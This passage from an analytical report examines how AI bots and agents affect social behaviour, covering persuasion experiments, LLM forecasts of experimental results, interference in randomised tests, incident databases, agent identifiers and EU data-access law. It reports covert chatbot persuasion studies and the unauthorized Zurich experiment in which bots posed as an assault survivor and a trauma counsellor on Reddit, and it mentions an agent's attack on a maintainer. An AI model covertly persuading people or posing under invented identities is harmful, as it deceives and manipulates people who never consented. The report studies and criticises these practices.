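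Shi and Gong had no comparison group of projects without bots, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. Conflict had been rising before adoption, and if projects adopt a bot when conflict is at its worst, some improvement would follow anyway. However, conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there, which counts against this explanation. Conflict may also have fallen because the bot took over tasks that people used to clash over, or because it arrived together with a new maintainer and better rules.

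Regular collaboration may have risen because some projects adopted a bot just as they were becoming active. Shi and Gong could calculate a conflict rate for only 2,383 projects in the year before adoption, compared with 2,868 in the year after, apparently because the others had no active human contributors. Such projects score zero for regular collaboration.

Both studies may be right. A project's maintainers choose their bot, know its name and can switch it off, whereas the bots in the protests were uninvited. Earlier research cited by Shi and Gong found that bots for reviewing code reduced communication between people, so a project could have both less conversation and less conflict. To separate such effects from everything else that changes when bots arrive, researchers have to decide who meets a bot. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) did this in *A field experiment of social influence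 and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*, using bots that gave people symbolic awards.

### A bot that may change whom people follow

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with and without a language-model bot. The experiment, run in late 2024, put 1,265 people into online groups of 10 to 28. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement on a five-point scale and gave a reason. They then saw three other answers and could revise their own. In the control groups, all three answers came from people. In the others, one came from a bot that had been told whether the statement was true and adapted its argument to the reader. Participants then chose three accounts to follow and repeated the process twice with new statements.

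People who saw the bot's answers moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the rest. Assignment was random, so the bot probably caused the difference. Of those who could follow the bot, 70.2% did so at least once. Participants could not be sure what it was. Afterwards, 51% of those with a bot and 22% of those without thought they had dealt with one.

Proma and colleagues also report that the bot led people to follow more accurate humans. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the accounts that people followed scored 1.55 on average in groups with the bot and 2.02 in groups without it. To keep the bot from improving the score directly, the researchers left out the most accurate account that each person followed. But this removes the bot in groups that had one and the most accurate human in groups that didn't.

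Suppose a participant would normally follow people who score 1, 2 and 3. Without a bot, the calculation drops the 1 and averages the other two, giving 2.5. With a bot, she has to give up one of the three to make room for it. If she picks at random, the remaining two score 2 on average. The result improves by half a point although her preferences about whom to follow haven't changed. The reported gap is 0.46, so the formula alone could account for much of it. This problem does not affect the evidence that the bot corrected people's own beliefs.

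The experiment also gave corrected beliefs little chance to spread. Each round brought a new statement, so someone who had learned from the bot that a claim about inflation was false had no occasion to pass this on. Following better-informed people could still have helped that person later, but Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot might spread false information just as well.

### A weak push on many people or a strong push on few

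The bot in that experiment argued openly. A machine that argues covertly could reach people who would never agree to a debate, but it seems to change each person's views very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

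Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts are 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of open persuasion may fade, however. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left, still far more than the 1 point from covert argument.

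The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, which rarely happens in everyday requests, so the comparison does not show that a covert argument is weaker than an open one of the same length. Velez and colleagues interpret the gap the same way. A chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger. Their explanation would reconcile two seemingly conflicting findings. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of such success outside experiments.

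The number of people a machine reaches can matter more than how much it influences each of them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a political firm that sent more than 3 million AI-written texts and got about 35,000 conversations. If every text went to a different person and every conversation had the full 21-point effect, about 7,350 people would change their answer. A covert chatbot that moved 3 million regular users by 1 point would change about 30,000 answers. But its operator would first need 3 million people to use it for weeks, and a 1-point effect is hard to distinguish from none.

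In the experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on the two sides would partly cancel out across a population. An operator with a cause would push everyone the same way. Even then, a small change in everyone's opinion might have no effect on their behaviour, or a large one. If covert persuasion lowered the threshold of every neighbour in the second petition group by one signature, everyone would sign, and no bot's name would be on the list.

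## How well can the effects be forecast before release?

Researchers found that covert persuasion does little to change people's views, but only after giving chatbots to volunteers for eight weeks. A developer would like to know this before release, while the product is still easy to change. People have tried to predict the effects of their own social interventions for much longer, and their results show that prediction is hard even with human precedents.

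### Friendly visits to 253 boys

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a doctor who taught at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to keep boys in two Massachusetts cities out of crime. Psychologists matched the boys in pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. From 1939, counsellors visited the boys chosen for help about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. The counsellors tutored them, took them on trips, advised their families and encouraged them to go to church and summer camp. The other boys got no special services. After wartime cuts, 253 pairs remained.

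McCord (1978), in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, found that the men who had received help had fared worse than the others in crime, health and work, although decades later they tended to say that the help had done them good. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe four follow-ups in *Cohort Profile*.

| Follow-up | Ages | Boys with a counsellor compared with boys without |
|---|---|---|
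| 1948 | 14–22 | 96 had appeared in court, against 92 |
| 1956 | 22–30 | 107 had a conviction for a serious crime, against 95 |
| 1975–79 | 42–53 | More repeat offending among those with a conviction, and more alcoholism, mental illness and early death |
| 2016–18 | 84–92 | No significant difference in mortality |

The differences in 1948 and 1956 were not statistically significant, so anyone who stopped checking after eleven years would have concluded that the programme did nothing. McCord later traced much of the harm to the summer camps, where boys may have taught one another to misbehave. If so, the harm came from the other boys rather than the counsellors. But the counsellors chose who went to camp and may have picked boys who were already heading for trouble.

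The harm may also have been smaller than is commonly believed. McCord's first analysis ignored the pairing, although a later one used it. Before the programme began, the boys without counsellors were also slightly better off on 19 of 20 measures. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the boys with counsellors had 1.05 times the other group's risk of dying by the end of 2017, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11. This result covers only deaths, so it doesn't change the findings on crime and drinking. Cabot expected years of friendly attention to reduce crime, but even on the most favourable reading of the evidence there was no measurable reduction.

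### Fifty-three ways to get people to the gym

Cabot's was the first randomised experiment in criminology, so he had no earlier trials to learn from. Behavioural scientists had many by 2021, when Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a "megastudy" of exercise. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines the term as a large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on one population, with the same measure of success. Milkman's team assigned 61,293 members of a gym chain to one of 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards, or to a control group.

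People in the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that 24 of the 53 programmes had a statistically significant effect, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 weekly visits, or 9% to 27%. The most successful programme rewarded people for coming back after a missed workout.

Behavioural science practitioners, public health academics and lay people forecast the results of one study, and their forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic, according to the study as quoted in Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (2022). *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that a rule that always predicts no effect did at least as well as the forecasts of 90 practitioners.

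The forecasters also failed to predict which programmes would work best, but Collins defends them. Each one saw only three programmes, and some programmes had just five forecasts from practitioners. With about a thousand people per programme, the results were also so noisy that even the most successful programme could not be distinguished statistically from more than half of the others. Telling people that many Americans exercise, and that the number is rising, added 0.345 visits a week. The version that left out the rising trend came last of the 53, slightly below the control group. The forecasters had expected similar results from both, and they may have been right, as the measured difference could be due to chance.

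A later megastudy of 22 text messages about vaccination was a fairer test of forecasters. Lay people's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6 and were about right on the average effect. The scientists who had designed the messages underestimated the average effect by about a quarter, and their forecasts did not correlate with the results. Neither group predicted which message would be most effective.

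### Awards from a bot

In the Reddit experiment by Oda and colleagues, the forecasters also had to guess how people would respond to a machine. The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 posts and comments to nine conditions. In eight of them, an account gave the writer a symbolic award worth a dollar, and in the ninth the writer got nothing. The account either announced that it was a bot or looked like a person's. Its message praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral sense, or said that the post had won a lottery.

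Oda and colleagues registered their predictions in advance. They expected bots to have more influence when they cited logic or a lottery, and apparent humans to have more when they praised empathy or morals. This was reasonable, since earlier research suggests that people trust machines to be rational but not to judge right and wrong. There was also a direct precedent in a previous Reddit experiment, which found that awards encouraged people to contribute.

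Over the next 12 hours, none of the eight kinds of award significantly increased how much people wrote. After a lottery award from a bot, people made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) than those who had received no award. They also made fewer contributions than people the bot had praised for empathy, although a lottery was supposedly one of the bot's better reasons for giving an award. One welcome indirect effect was that other users gave more votes to a writer's later contributions after an apparent human had praised the writer's morals (p = 0.048).

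These p-values are uncorrected, which makes them weaker evidence than they look. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the award really had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05, so a test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of a false alarm. In 20 such tests, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

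1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Oda and colleagues compared nine groups on many outcomes. They had planned to use the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter limit the more comparisons there are, but decided against it after the surprising results. Even a correction for only the eight comparisons with the no-award group on a single outcome would have required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006. The p-value for the number of words was 0.009. The drop in activity after bot lotteries is therefore a reason to run another experiment, and developers should not yet treat it as a fact about people.

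The same caution applies to the failed predictions. With about 270 people per condition and very uneven activity on Reddit, the experiment could have missed small benefits. The researchers are reluctant to collect more data, because the users had not consented and the awards did not seem to help them. The precedent may also have been out of date, because Reddit had replaced its award system since the earlier experiment, which had used anonymous awards and larger groups.

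### Asking a language model

Language models offer a cheaper way to make such forecasts. One method is to simulate the experiment:

1. Describe a person to the model, for example by age, sex, education and political views.
2. Show the model what the control group would see, or what the treated group would see, and ask how this person would answer.
3. Repeat this for many such people in each group.
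4. Subtract the control group's average answer from the treated group's.

If support for a policy averages 54 out of 100 among simulated people who read a message and 51 among those who didn't, the forecast effect is 3 points. In the other method, the model reads the plan of the experiment and forecasts the effect directly, often with a range, without simulating people.

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026, first circulated in 2024), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers to 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Its forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, though they overstated the size of the effects. For another 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

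Other early tests also had mixed results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast one large study of emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on something else, such as who receives the treatment. This is a serious gap for forecasting side effects, because an assistant may help most users but harm those who have just lost a relative. Park and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of real people and checked them against the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social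 Agents* (2025) reviews such work and mentions blind spots in forecasts involving gender, ethnicity or social norms.

In the most recent and most demanding test, Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the public plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked for direct forecasts. Each model forecast only results that came out after its training data ended, and none had internet access. The table compares average squared errors, which give large misses more weight, for 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026.

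| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect from anything | 0.040 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

The rule that matched the practitioners in the gym study has errors nearly twice as large here as those of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in 2026. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. When they were asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, the ranges from five of the six models did so close to 80% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors.

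An error of 0.053 is small for an economist choosing between job training schemes, but not for someone looking for a slight effect on millions of people. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A forecaster whose typical error matched Astra's could easily have predicted no effect, or one in the wrong direction.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

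When developers have no experiment to compare a simulation with, they may judge it by whether its simulated people answer like real people. An invented example shows why this can mislead them. Its figures are average support for a policy, out of 100.

| | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| Simulation A | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Simulation B | 48 | 54 | 6 |

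Simulation A forecasts the effect exactly because its two errors cancel out, even though its answers are 10 points off. Simulation B looks more realistic, since its answers are only 2 points off, but it forecasts an effect three times its true size.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem in a real experiment. In it, 59,508 people in 62 countries were given one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three language models simulated each participant. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points out of 100, only slightly more than the predictions of simple statistical models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of how the messages and exercises changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models. Across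 countries, the realism of the simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with the accuracy of the estimated effects.

Attempts to make the answers more realistic could make the forecasts worse. When Li and Ji showed the models how similar people had answered, individual answers improved, but Claude's error in forecasting the effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. All the models were worst at forecasting actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing something about it was 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in GPT's simulation. The simulated people acted on their beliefs more than real people do, which is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting how people will treat one another.

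The three models were small and already old, so today's best models may do better. Further training can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the distribution of its answers matched people's 26% better than before the training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. But this measures realism, so given Li and Ji's results, one would also want to see the model's errors in predicting effects.

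### New to the model or new to the world

The main objection to all these forecasts is again the Lucas critique. The models are based on how people behaved in the past, and people may behave differently when they encounter an unfamiliar kind of actor.

Tests on unpublished studies answer only part of this objection. They show that a model isn't simply remembering the results. GPT-4's correlations stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended. Vivalt's models still beat the average of the other papers when up to half of the papers were removed, starting with those the models had forecast best, where a leak was most likely. But a new study can test an old idea. Vivalt's sample includes school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, and people had argued about the likely effects of both for years.

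Li and Ji came closer to a test with new treatments by rewriting three of the climate messages to weaken or reverse their arguments. The simulated effect on beliefs generally fell when a message argued the other way, but the simulated effect on actions changed in no consistent direction. No human participants read the rewritten messages, so the true effects are unknown, though it would be surprising if the argument mattered so little to what people did.

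Jacy Anthis, a defender of simulation quoted in Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, concedes that language models generalise poorly to new settings. He is still optimistic because rough methods have already given promising results. Another defence is that a simulation can produce results the model could not have given if asked directly. In *Automated Social Science*, language models played the bidders in an auction. The simulated outcomes closely matched auction theory, although the model's direct predictions of the final prices were inaccurate. If behaviour follows from people's goals and the rules of the situation, a simulation may correctly predict what happens in a new situation without any record of it.

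That reply is convincing for auctions, where the goals and rules are clear. It is less convincing for the narrow road, where people with no crash to fear did not go back to taking turns even when the payoffs favoured it. A more direct test would be to have models forecast only experiments in which the treatment is itself a machine, such as the Reddit awards, and compare their errors with those for ordinary treatments. If the errors were similar, the objection would be much weaker, at least for people's first reactions. Testing forecasts of how people react after a year of living with agents would take longer.

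### Rare harms and people outside the experiment

Nearly all of this evidence concerns average effects on the people who received the treatment. A good forecast of the average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an assistant improves 999 friendships in every 1,000 by 0.05 standard deviations and damages the other one by 2. The average effect is

0.999 × 0.05 − 0.001 × 2 ≈ 0.048

A developer who forecast an average effect of 0.05 would be almost exactly right, but if 10 million users each had one such friendship, 10,000 friendships would suffer badly. The models' ranges don't help here because they only show where the average will fall, not how badly the worst-affected person will fare.

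Vivalt's sample also contains few harmful effects. Most of the studies tested interventions that somebody hoped would work, and most results were positive or close to zero. High accuracy on such a sample is weak evidence that a model can predict harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments are limited in another way, because they record participants' answers and not how participants later treated their friends.

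To forecast indirect effects, researchers can let simulated people talk to one another. But when a behaviour is close to spreading through a group by chain reaction, a simulation whose people respond slightly too little to one another will badly underestimate the spread. A simulation could also overestimate it, because simulated people who act on their beliefs too readily would probably pass a behaviour on too readily. A rumour might then spread widely in the simulation but die out in a real town.

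Vivalt suggests that researchers concentrate on topics where the models' ranges are widest, especially if the answer could change a decision. A developer could likewise reserve its trials with real people for the effects its forecasts leave most uncertain. But a model gives a range only for outcomes that someone thinks to ask about. Cabot's staff could have asked for a forecast of convictions, school marks or church attendance without wondering what the boys would learn from one another at camp. A developer can also ask a model to suggest such questions, but these studies scored only the models' answers and didn't test whether the models could suggest the right questions.

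## How can side effects be detected after release?

After release, a developer can observe what people do instead of predicting it, but still needs a comparison to tell which changes the system caused. Developers usually run a randomised test, which is reliable when each person's result depends only on whether that person has the system. Social interventions often violate this condition, and developers can't tell from the test results alone when this has happened.

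### Five hundred appointments

Suppose 1,000 people in a town compete for 500 appointments with a specialist, so each has a 50% chance. A developer gives 500 of them, picked at random, an assistant that looks for openings day and night. Of these, 300 (60%) get an appointment, which leaves 200 for the other 500 people, whose success rate falls to 40%. The developer sees a gain of 20 percentage points between the groups, but the total number of people who get an appointment is still 500. If the developer then gives everyone the assistant, everyone's chance returns to 50%.

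The test assumes what statisticians call no interference between units: one person's result must not depend on who else gets the treatment. Let Y(1, s) be the success rate of people with the assistant when a share s of the town has it, and Y(0, s) the success rate of people without it. The developer measured

Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 60% − 40% = 20 points

but the town needs to know

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 50% − 50% = 0

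If there were no interference, s would make no difference and the two results would be the same.

Interference can also hide a benefit. In the colour game, bots shortened deadlocks even between people with no bot as a neighbour. Comparing players next to a bot with other players in the same group would have understated the improvement, because both sets of players benefited.

Researchers can fix this by randomising whole towns, each with its own appointments. If everybody in ten towns gets the assistant and nobody in ten others does, the success rate is 50% in both sets, and the researchers correctly find no gain. They learn more if they also vary the share of people who get it. The table assumes that the assistant always makes its user 1.5 times as likely to succeed as someone without it.

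| Share of the town with the assistant | Success with it | Success without it | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 54.5% | 36.4% | 50% |
| Everybody | 50% | – | 50% |

An ordinary test would find an advantage of 18 to 22 points in each of the three middle towns. The falling figures in the third column show who is worse off as a result.

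In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used these same five shares to study help with finding work for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned a share to each of 235 local labour markets, then randomly chose that share of job seekers to get help. After eight months, the job seekers chosen for help were more likely to have a stable job than those left out. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of those left out, especially where the labour market was weak. The programme had very little net benefit.

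The assistant could still be useful even if the total gain is zero. It might save its users hours on the phone, or cancel appointments they no longer need so that fewer slots go to waste. It might also move appointments from people who cannot use such a tool to people who can. Of these effects, a count of appointments would capture only the reduction in wasted slots.

Researchers still test AI systems on individuals, often for good reasons. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a Swiss trial of a placement tool in which researchers randomised 2,050 refugee cases one at a time between 2020 and 2023. Comparing individuals cannot by itself show whether some of the refugees' jobs would otherwise have gone to other job seekers nearby. Any such displacement was probably small, because each group had only about a thousand cases, spread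 over more than three years. It could become larger if the system placed every refugee in the country.

### The price of randomising towns

People in the same town share doctors, employers and local news, so their answers to a survey resemble one another and each extra resident adds less information. Compared with a test on individuals, a test on towns needs more people by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

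where m is the number of people measured in each town and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11.

The shift in attitudes after eight weeks of covert persuasion is 0.034 standard deviations. A simple test on individuals needs about 27,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. A test on whole towns needs about 300,000 people in 300 towns if the correlation between residents of the same town (ρ) is 0.01. Measuring more people in each town would hardly help, because at that correlation no town can provide more information than 100 independent people would.

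Comparing towns can also mislead if patients can book in the next town. A town with the assistant and a neighbour without it then form a single pool of 2,000 people and 1,000 appointments. The success rates are again 60% and 40%, the same error as in the cheaper test.

Researchers therefore look for groups whose members have little effect on people outside them. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a Facebook test of a product for job seekers, which randomised whole commuting zones because people mostly look for work near home. The paper also describes measuring interference by comparing untreated people in untreated groups with untreated people who have treated users around them. In one such comparison, most differences were not significant, but there was a small difference in how many people who posted content got any feedback, probably because some of their viewers had the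 new version.

This suggests that an ordinary test is good enough for many features. The risk of missing side effects is greatest where people compete for something scarce or respond closely to one another. Effects on friendship are hard to test because friendships cross commuting zones.

### Watching a system in use

Many developers release a product in stages, which lets them stop before a fault reaches everyone. Researchers can also use a staged release to compare people who have the product with people who don't yet have it. Muse, for example, reached Britain about two months after North America, so researchers could have compared people in the two places during that time. But Meta chose the order, and Americans also had an election in those months, so any differences might not have been due to Muse. The comparison would be much more convincing if developers randomly chose which towns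 got a product first. It would still end once every town had the product, perhaps long before friendships had time to weaken.

To find slower effects, a developer can withhold the system from a small group for a year or more. This is worthwhile because the most worrying differences in the follow-ups of Cabot's boys emerged only after decades. But people in the group still live among users. If their friends send them machine-written apologies, their friendships may suffer as much as everybody else's, and the groups will hardly differ. Some people in the group will also get an agent from another company.

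Researchers can measure ties between people directly, as Li and colleagues did with reposts among Black Lives Matter activists. This method comes closest to measuring the effects that matter here, because it can include people who never used a machine. But a missing tie is hard to interpret. Only about 60% of the accounts classed as human were still active in the September data, and the measure for individuals covered only people active in all three periods. If the bots drove someone off Twitter, that would not count as a loss of cohesion. Two activists who moved to a private chat would seem to have lost touch, although they might have become closer.

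Developers also study how people use their systems without reading individual conversations. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without private details and then groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups that include enough different users. Grouping can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, the tool exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each request looked harmless.

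A developer could learn from usage data that thousands of people want help with apologies, but not whether their friends accepted them. The friends' replies can be hard to recognise even when users paste them into the conversation. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard format for a conversation has a single "user" role for all human input. If someone pastes in a message from her sister, the assistant may treat the sister's words as the user's own. An agent with access to the user's email could follow the replies, but its developer would then be collecting data about people who had never agreed to it.

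### Incidents that reach a database

Reports from the public can reveal effects that no developer thought to measure. The public AI Incident Database groups published accounts of the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. Its definition of an incident includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly.

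In practice, both collections favour events that somebody can date, describe and blame on a machine. The attack on Scott Shambaugh entered the AI Incident Database because he wrote about it publicly and journalists covered it. A person who gradually hears less from an old friend has no event to report and may never suspect that an assistant played a part. Good side effects are missing altogether because neither collection looks for them.

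A database also doesn't show the rate of harm. If reports double while the number of users grows fourfold, harm per user may have halved, or people may have become less likely to report it. Early accounts go out of date as well. The database's copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post still describes an agent "of unknown ownership" because he wrote it before the operator came forward anonymously. Incident reports are therefore a good source of questions for a proper study, but they are poor evidence of how common an effect is.

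### Tracing an act to its operator

An incident report is more useful if someone can trace the act. An investigator starts with an account, determines whether a person or an agent controls it, identifies the software and the model, and then looks for the operator. Each step needs different evidence. In MJ Rathbun's case, the account's active hours made it likely that an agent controlled it, but they did not identify the operator. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and the law all rely on being able to trace an action to an individual.

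Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system should carry its own identifier. The identifier would be linked to information such as which system the copy belongs to, what safety certificates that system has and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Someone who received a strange message could then check who was responsible and ask them to stop.

Identifiers would help most with careless operators, who will probably keep the software's default settings. If the software registers agents by default, their agents will have identifiers. A malicious operator can remove the identifier or have the agent use a website through a browser, as a person would. Platforms could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to recognise them as agents.

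Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A woman who uses an agent to deal with a violent former husband should not have to reveal her address through it. A registry could release names only to investigators with legal authority, though people would have to trust whoever ran it.

Even a perfect identifier shows only who acted, so researchers would still need the methods above to find out whether the act changed anyone's behavior. But identifiers could improve those methods. If each identifier recorded the model and its version, researchers could count the copies of one model in a discussion, and would no longer have to guess from posting habits which accounts are bots.

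### What European law requires

Developers and platforms hold most of the data needed to study side effects after release. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online services adopted in 2022, gives outsiders some access to it. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires these companies to assess systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must do this every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. For fundamental rights, the regulation refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects". The duty therefore covers an unforeseeable effect only after it has happened, and a company can assess it only if someone has noticed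 it.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms. All three have until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) point out that the decision is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. They argue that ordinary chat may still count as a "related system" that OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, the assessment could miss many social side effects, because few people need a web search to get advice on a quarrel.

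Companies already subject to the law have begun to take such effects more seriously. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that generative AI now appears throughout the companies' assessments, whereas most had treated it as an emerging threat in 2025. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports do not establish whether users are safe. TikTok counted 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated in a year, but it is unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this represents.

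Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts and likes. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator, which then orders the company to provide it. Internal data can include what individual users saw and the results of a company's own tests of its algorithms, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, a report on a November 2026 meeting in Paris. If a company had tested a feature by withholding it from some users, researchers could learn from the results without running an experiment themselves.

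Researchers have been able to apply for companies' internal data since October 2025, but progress has been slow. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A day later, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had yet obtained any data. Applications go through two rounds of assessment before the company is ordered to provide data. The company can then ask for changes, and mediation may follow, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine were reporting that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to study Google's AI summaries and their effect on news sites, but AlgorithmWatch's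 own page, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, describes only a request.

Public data has been hard to get too, at least from X. The Commission found that X accepted 4.7% of requests, which was one of the reasons for a fine of €120 million. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International public data for research before the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling lets researchers sue in the country where they are based. X has since promised free access and quicker decisions, and the Commission accepted its plan in July. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the promise will last and thinks the only way to check it is to apply for access and see what happens.

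Even with faster decisions, the procedure would be hard to use for unanticipated effects, because researchers must say precisely which data they want and which systemic risk it will help them understand. Companies have to publish catalogues of their internal data, which makes it easier to request the right file. But a researcher who suspects only that people have started treating one another differently may not be able to name a risk or a file. Researchers also can't take the data at face value, since the company being studied supplies it. The law places its duties on large services, so an agent on somebody's home computer is relevant under the law only when it acts on one of those services. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission began a review of the whole law on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November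 2027.

### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers who cannot get suitable data may run their own experiments. A University of Zurich team did so to test whether AI-written comments could change people's minds. It used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team's bots posted more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes some of their invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

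The forum banned AI-generated comments, and its members did not know about the experiment. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the team's 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of the same article. The filters did not reveal who ran the accounts. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers emailed them, and told the members on 26 April 2025.

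In their email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but called it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind" given the subject's importance to society. This claim has some merit, because people may behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine, so a test with full disclosure might not show what covert bots can do.

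The moderators replied that the study was neither necessary nor new. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI had already used the forum's archive to study persuasion without experimenting on anyone there. They did not oppose research in general and had helped more than a dozen teams. An archive may well be enough to study how persuasive a comment is. The researchers' argument is stronger for studying how a community changes when bots join it, because an archive cannot show that.

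It still does not justify the experiment. A member who had been assaulted might have answered the invented survivor with painful details of her own life, and nobody had asked whether she accepted that risk. Disclosing the experiment could also do harm, because members then had reason to wonder which of their earlier opponents had been real. That suspicion would be a side effect of the intervention, and the experiment was not set up to measure it.

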